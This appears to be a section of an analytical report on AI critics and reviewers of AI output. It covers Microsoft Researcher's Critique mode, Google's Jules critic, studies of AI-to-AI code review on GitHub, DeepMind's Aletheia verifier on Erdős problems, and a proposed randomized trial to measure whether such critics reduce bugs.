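### Critics that work before the user sees the result

Microsoft's Researcher writes reports using the web and a company's own documents. In its Critique mode, introduced in March 2026, GPT drafts the report and Claude reviews it. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes Claude's job as strengthening the report's structure and completeness. The Tech Outlook's *Microsoft introduces two new multi-model capabilities in Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher* also lists validating claims among its tasks. According to Cloud Wars, the reviewing model produces the improved report itself, rather than only critiquing the draft.

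Microsoft tested this mode on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks in ten fields. Microsoft's *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) reports that the mode scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity Deep Research running Claude Opus 4.6. This was a 13.88% improvement, which implies scores of about 57 for Researcher and 50 for Perplexity. The standard error was 1.9 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

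The critic may not be the explanation either, because the two products come from different companies and can differ in their models, search tools and instructions. Microsoft added only the result with Critique to its chart and took all the other scores, including Perplexity's, from the paper that introduced DRACO. It is unclear whether Microsoft has tested Researcher without Critique.

Such a test would be easy to arrange, because users can already choose GPT alone. Comparing that option with Critique would measure the effect of the second pass. Claude alone would be another useful control, since Critique might score higher just because Claude writes the final version. A third option, Model Council, has both models write full reports and then summarizes where they agree and differ. Comparing it with Critique would help show whether the second model is more useful for reviewing a draft or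 for writing another one.

A reposted news item, *Microsoft adds multi-model AI to Copilot Researcher, raising accuracy stakes* (2026), quotes Microsoft as saying the largest improvement, 3.33 points, was in breadth and depth of analysis. An editor that adds material could produce that result without finding any errors. The item does not give the baseline for this figure, so it is weak evidence about how the system works.

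Google's Jules critic, announced in August 2025, reviews code but leaves repairs to Jules. It reads the finished change and its description, flags problems and returns the code to Jules. The process ends when the critic has nothing left to flag. The first version could not use tools, although Google planned to add them.

With this stopping rule, the critic's final approval may mean only that Jules has produced a version whose faults the critic cannot detect. The exchange also happens before users receive the code, so they cannot accept or reject individual objections as they can with the OpenAI and Anthropic reviewers. Google's announcement listed goals such as better test coverage and stronger security but gave no measurements.

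### AI reviews of AI-written code on GitHub

Researchers outside these companies can study public pull requests on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) looked for the signatures and account names that AI tools leave behind. In data from January 2024 to April 2026, they identified 2.83 million pull requests written by AI agents. Of these, 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one AI review. The number with an AI review grew from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third.

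In about 84% of the reviewed cases, the same product wrote and reviewed the code, and in most of these that product was GitHub Copilot. Shared blind spots are therefore a practical concern, although one product may run several models. Different products may also use the same model.

Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those by other products. Devin and Amazon Q showed similar gaps, while Codex showed almost none. Leniency toward their own code might be expected to produce the opposite pattern. But a minority of pull requests with many comments accounted for most of the difference, and the two groups may have contained different kinds of code. A product could also comment more on its own code and still be lenient toward a particular kind of error.

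The content of reviews also varied. CodeRabbit, a product that only reviews code, labeled 35.0% of its comments on Claude Code's work as suggestions to restructure working code, compared with 10.5% on Copilot's. The two agents worked on different tasks and projects, which may explain some of the gap. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not check whether any comment was correct, and their data leave out human reviews, so the study measures how common AI review has become rather than how well it works.

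Chowdhury and Ferdous found that projects merged 45.2% of the 281 AI-written pull requests that only AI tools had commented on, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. They see this as a reason to keep human reviewers. However, maintainers may not comment on changes that don't interest them, which would lower the merge rate in the AI-only group whatever the tools did. Merge rate is also an ambiguous measure of a critic, because a good critic should stop some bad changes.

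In the same study, Chowdhury and Ferdous attribute part of the gap to unhelpful comments. Among the 98 AI-only pull requests that projects closed without merging, 60.2% had reviews in which at most 30% of comments contained words associated with important problems, such as crashes or security flaws. They did not apply this measure to merged pull requests, so it is unclear whether those had better comments.

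AI review has not clearly reduced the workload of human code reviewers. Of the 2,590 respondents to the *Level Up!* survey, 82% had used AI for review, and they were slightly more likely than the others to report difficulty with the volume of reviews. Overloaded reviewers may be more likely to use AI, so the survey doesn't show that the tools add to their workload.

### Expert grades for answers that passed a checker

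Unlike the product figures, the results of a Google DeepMind project include expert judgment of nearly everything that got past an internal critic. The project's mathematics agent, Aletheia, has a generator, a verifier and a reviser, which keep working on a solution until the verifier approves it or the system reaches a preset limit.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open in an online database. It returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians judged 12 of these ambiguous and graded the other 200:

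| Grade | Answers | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not for the intended problem | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

An answer that had passed the verifier was therefore still more likely to be wrong than right. That does not prove the verifier was poor, because the problems were very hard and most of the generator's answers may have been wrong. Nobody graded the attempts the system held back, and very different verifiers could have produced the same result.

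For example, suppose that, leaving aside the ambiguous cases, Aletheia had one candidate answer for each of the other 688 problems. If 70 were technically correct, the verifier passed 63 of them (90%) and 137 of the 618 wrong ones (22%), which would make it a good critic. If 210 were technically correct, it passed 30% of the right answers and 29% of the wrong ones, which is barely better than chance. Grading even a random sample of the rejected answers would show which case is closer to the truth.

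The 50 answers to the wrong problem are a clearer sign of a shared error. Aletheia had not received the database's conventions for technical terms, so it often chose a valid reading that Erdős had not intended, and the verifier accepted the answer.

Further checking of the 13 successes showed that nine already had solutions in the literature, leaving four that appeared to be new. The team had earlier counted nine as new. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, warns that AI results on Erdős problems "are not exchangeable trials", because expert review, formal proof checking and a developer's own account support different claims.

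In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) compared Aletheia with Deep Think, a reasoning system that explores several ideas in parallel, using the same underlying model for both. Deep Think solved eight of the 13 Erdős problems with about twice as much computation. The comparison favors Aletheia because the researchers chose problems it had already solved, and it might not have solved all 13 again.

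Their benchmark results are not subject to that selection. On 30 olympiad-level problems, Aletheia scored 93%, higher than Deep Think at any amount of computation tested. It also did better on a set of PhD-level exercises, where it answered fewer than 60% of the questions but got more than 82% of those right. The comparison with Deep Think is close to an equal-computation baseline, and human experts graded the answers. The results support the whole cycle of generating, checking and revising, but they don't show how much the verifier contributed.

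Later versions also did better on research problems. FirstProof is a set of ten problems that mathematicians had solved but whose solutions were not yet public. Two runs of Aletheia, each with a newer model, answered the same six problems and declined the other four. By majority expert opinion, nine of the 12 answers were correct, though the experts were split on one of them. FirstProof's problems were also stated more clearly than many of the Erdős problems, so the newer models are not the only reason for the better result.

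### What a randomized rollout would measure

A company could learn much more from its own product by running the critic on every pull request and hiding its comments on a random subset. The two groups of pull requests would then differ only by chance and in whether anyone saw the comments. The company could also use the hidden comments to count how many of the reported bugs the authors or human reviewers would have fixed anyway, which an acceptance rate doesn't measure.

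The main outcome should be the number of bugs that reach users, measured by later repairs, reversed changes and service failures. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes. This is closer to the right measure than acceptance, but they give no numbers or comparison group.

Later bug fixes are an imperfect measure of defects in earlier code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied AI-written changes at one company and found that developers submitted a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. But they also submitted new features 4.8 points more often. Defects in the earlier code should not cause new features, so the developers were mostly just busier. A trial of a critic could make the same comparison with new features, and should link each bug fix to the code it corrects.

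The trial should also record how long changes take to merge, how much time people spend on false alarms and how carefully they read the code themselves. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. If human reviewers check less when the critic finds nothing, a critic that catches real bugs could still leave the total unchanged. Developers who work in both groups might carry their habits from one to the other, so randomizing whole teams may be better than randomizing individual pull requests.

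Randomization alone would not reveal bugs that nobody notices. Experts could look for these in a random sample of changes from both groups, without knowing which changes had been reviewed. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also propose planting known faults in realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers that use the generator's model, a related model and an independent model. As a baseline, another group could receive extra tests or a second revision by the generator instead of the critic, at equal cost.

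A trial of this kind needs many pull requests, but the large vendors have enough. Suppose 5% of merged changes cause a bug that someone later has to fix, and a critic reduces that to 4%. The trial would need about 6,700 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Randomizing by team would require more, because changes by one team resemble each other. OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day in 2025.
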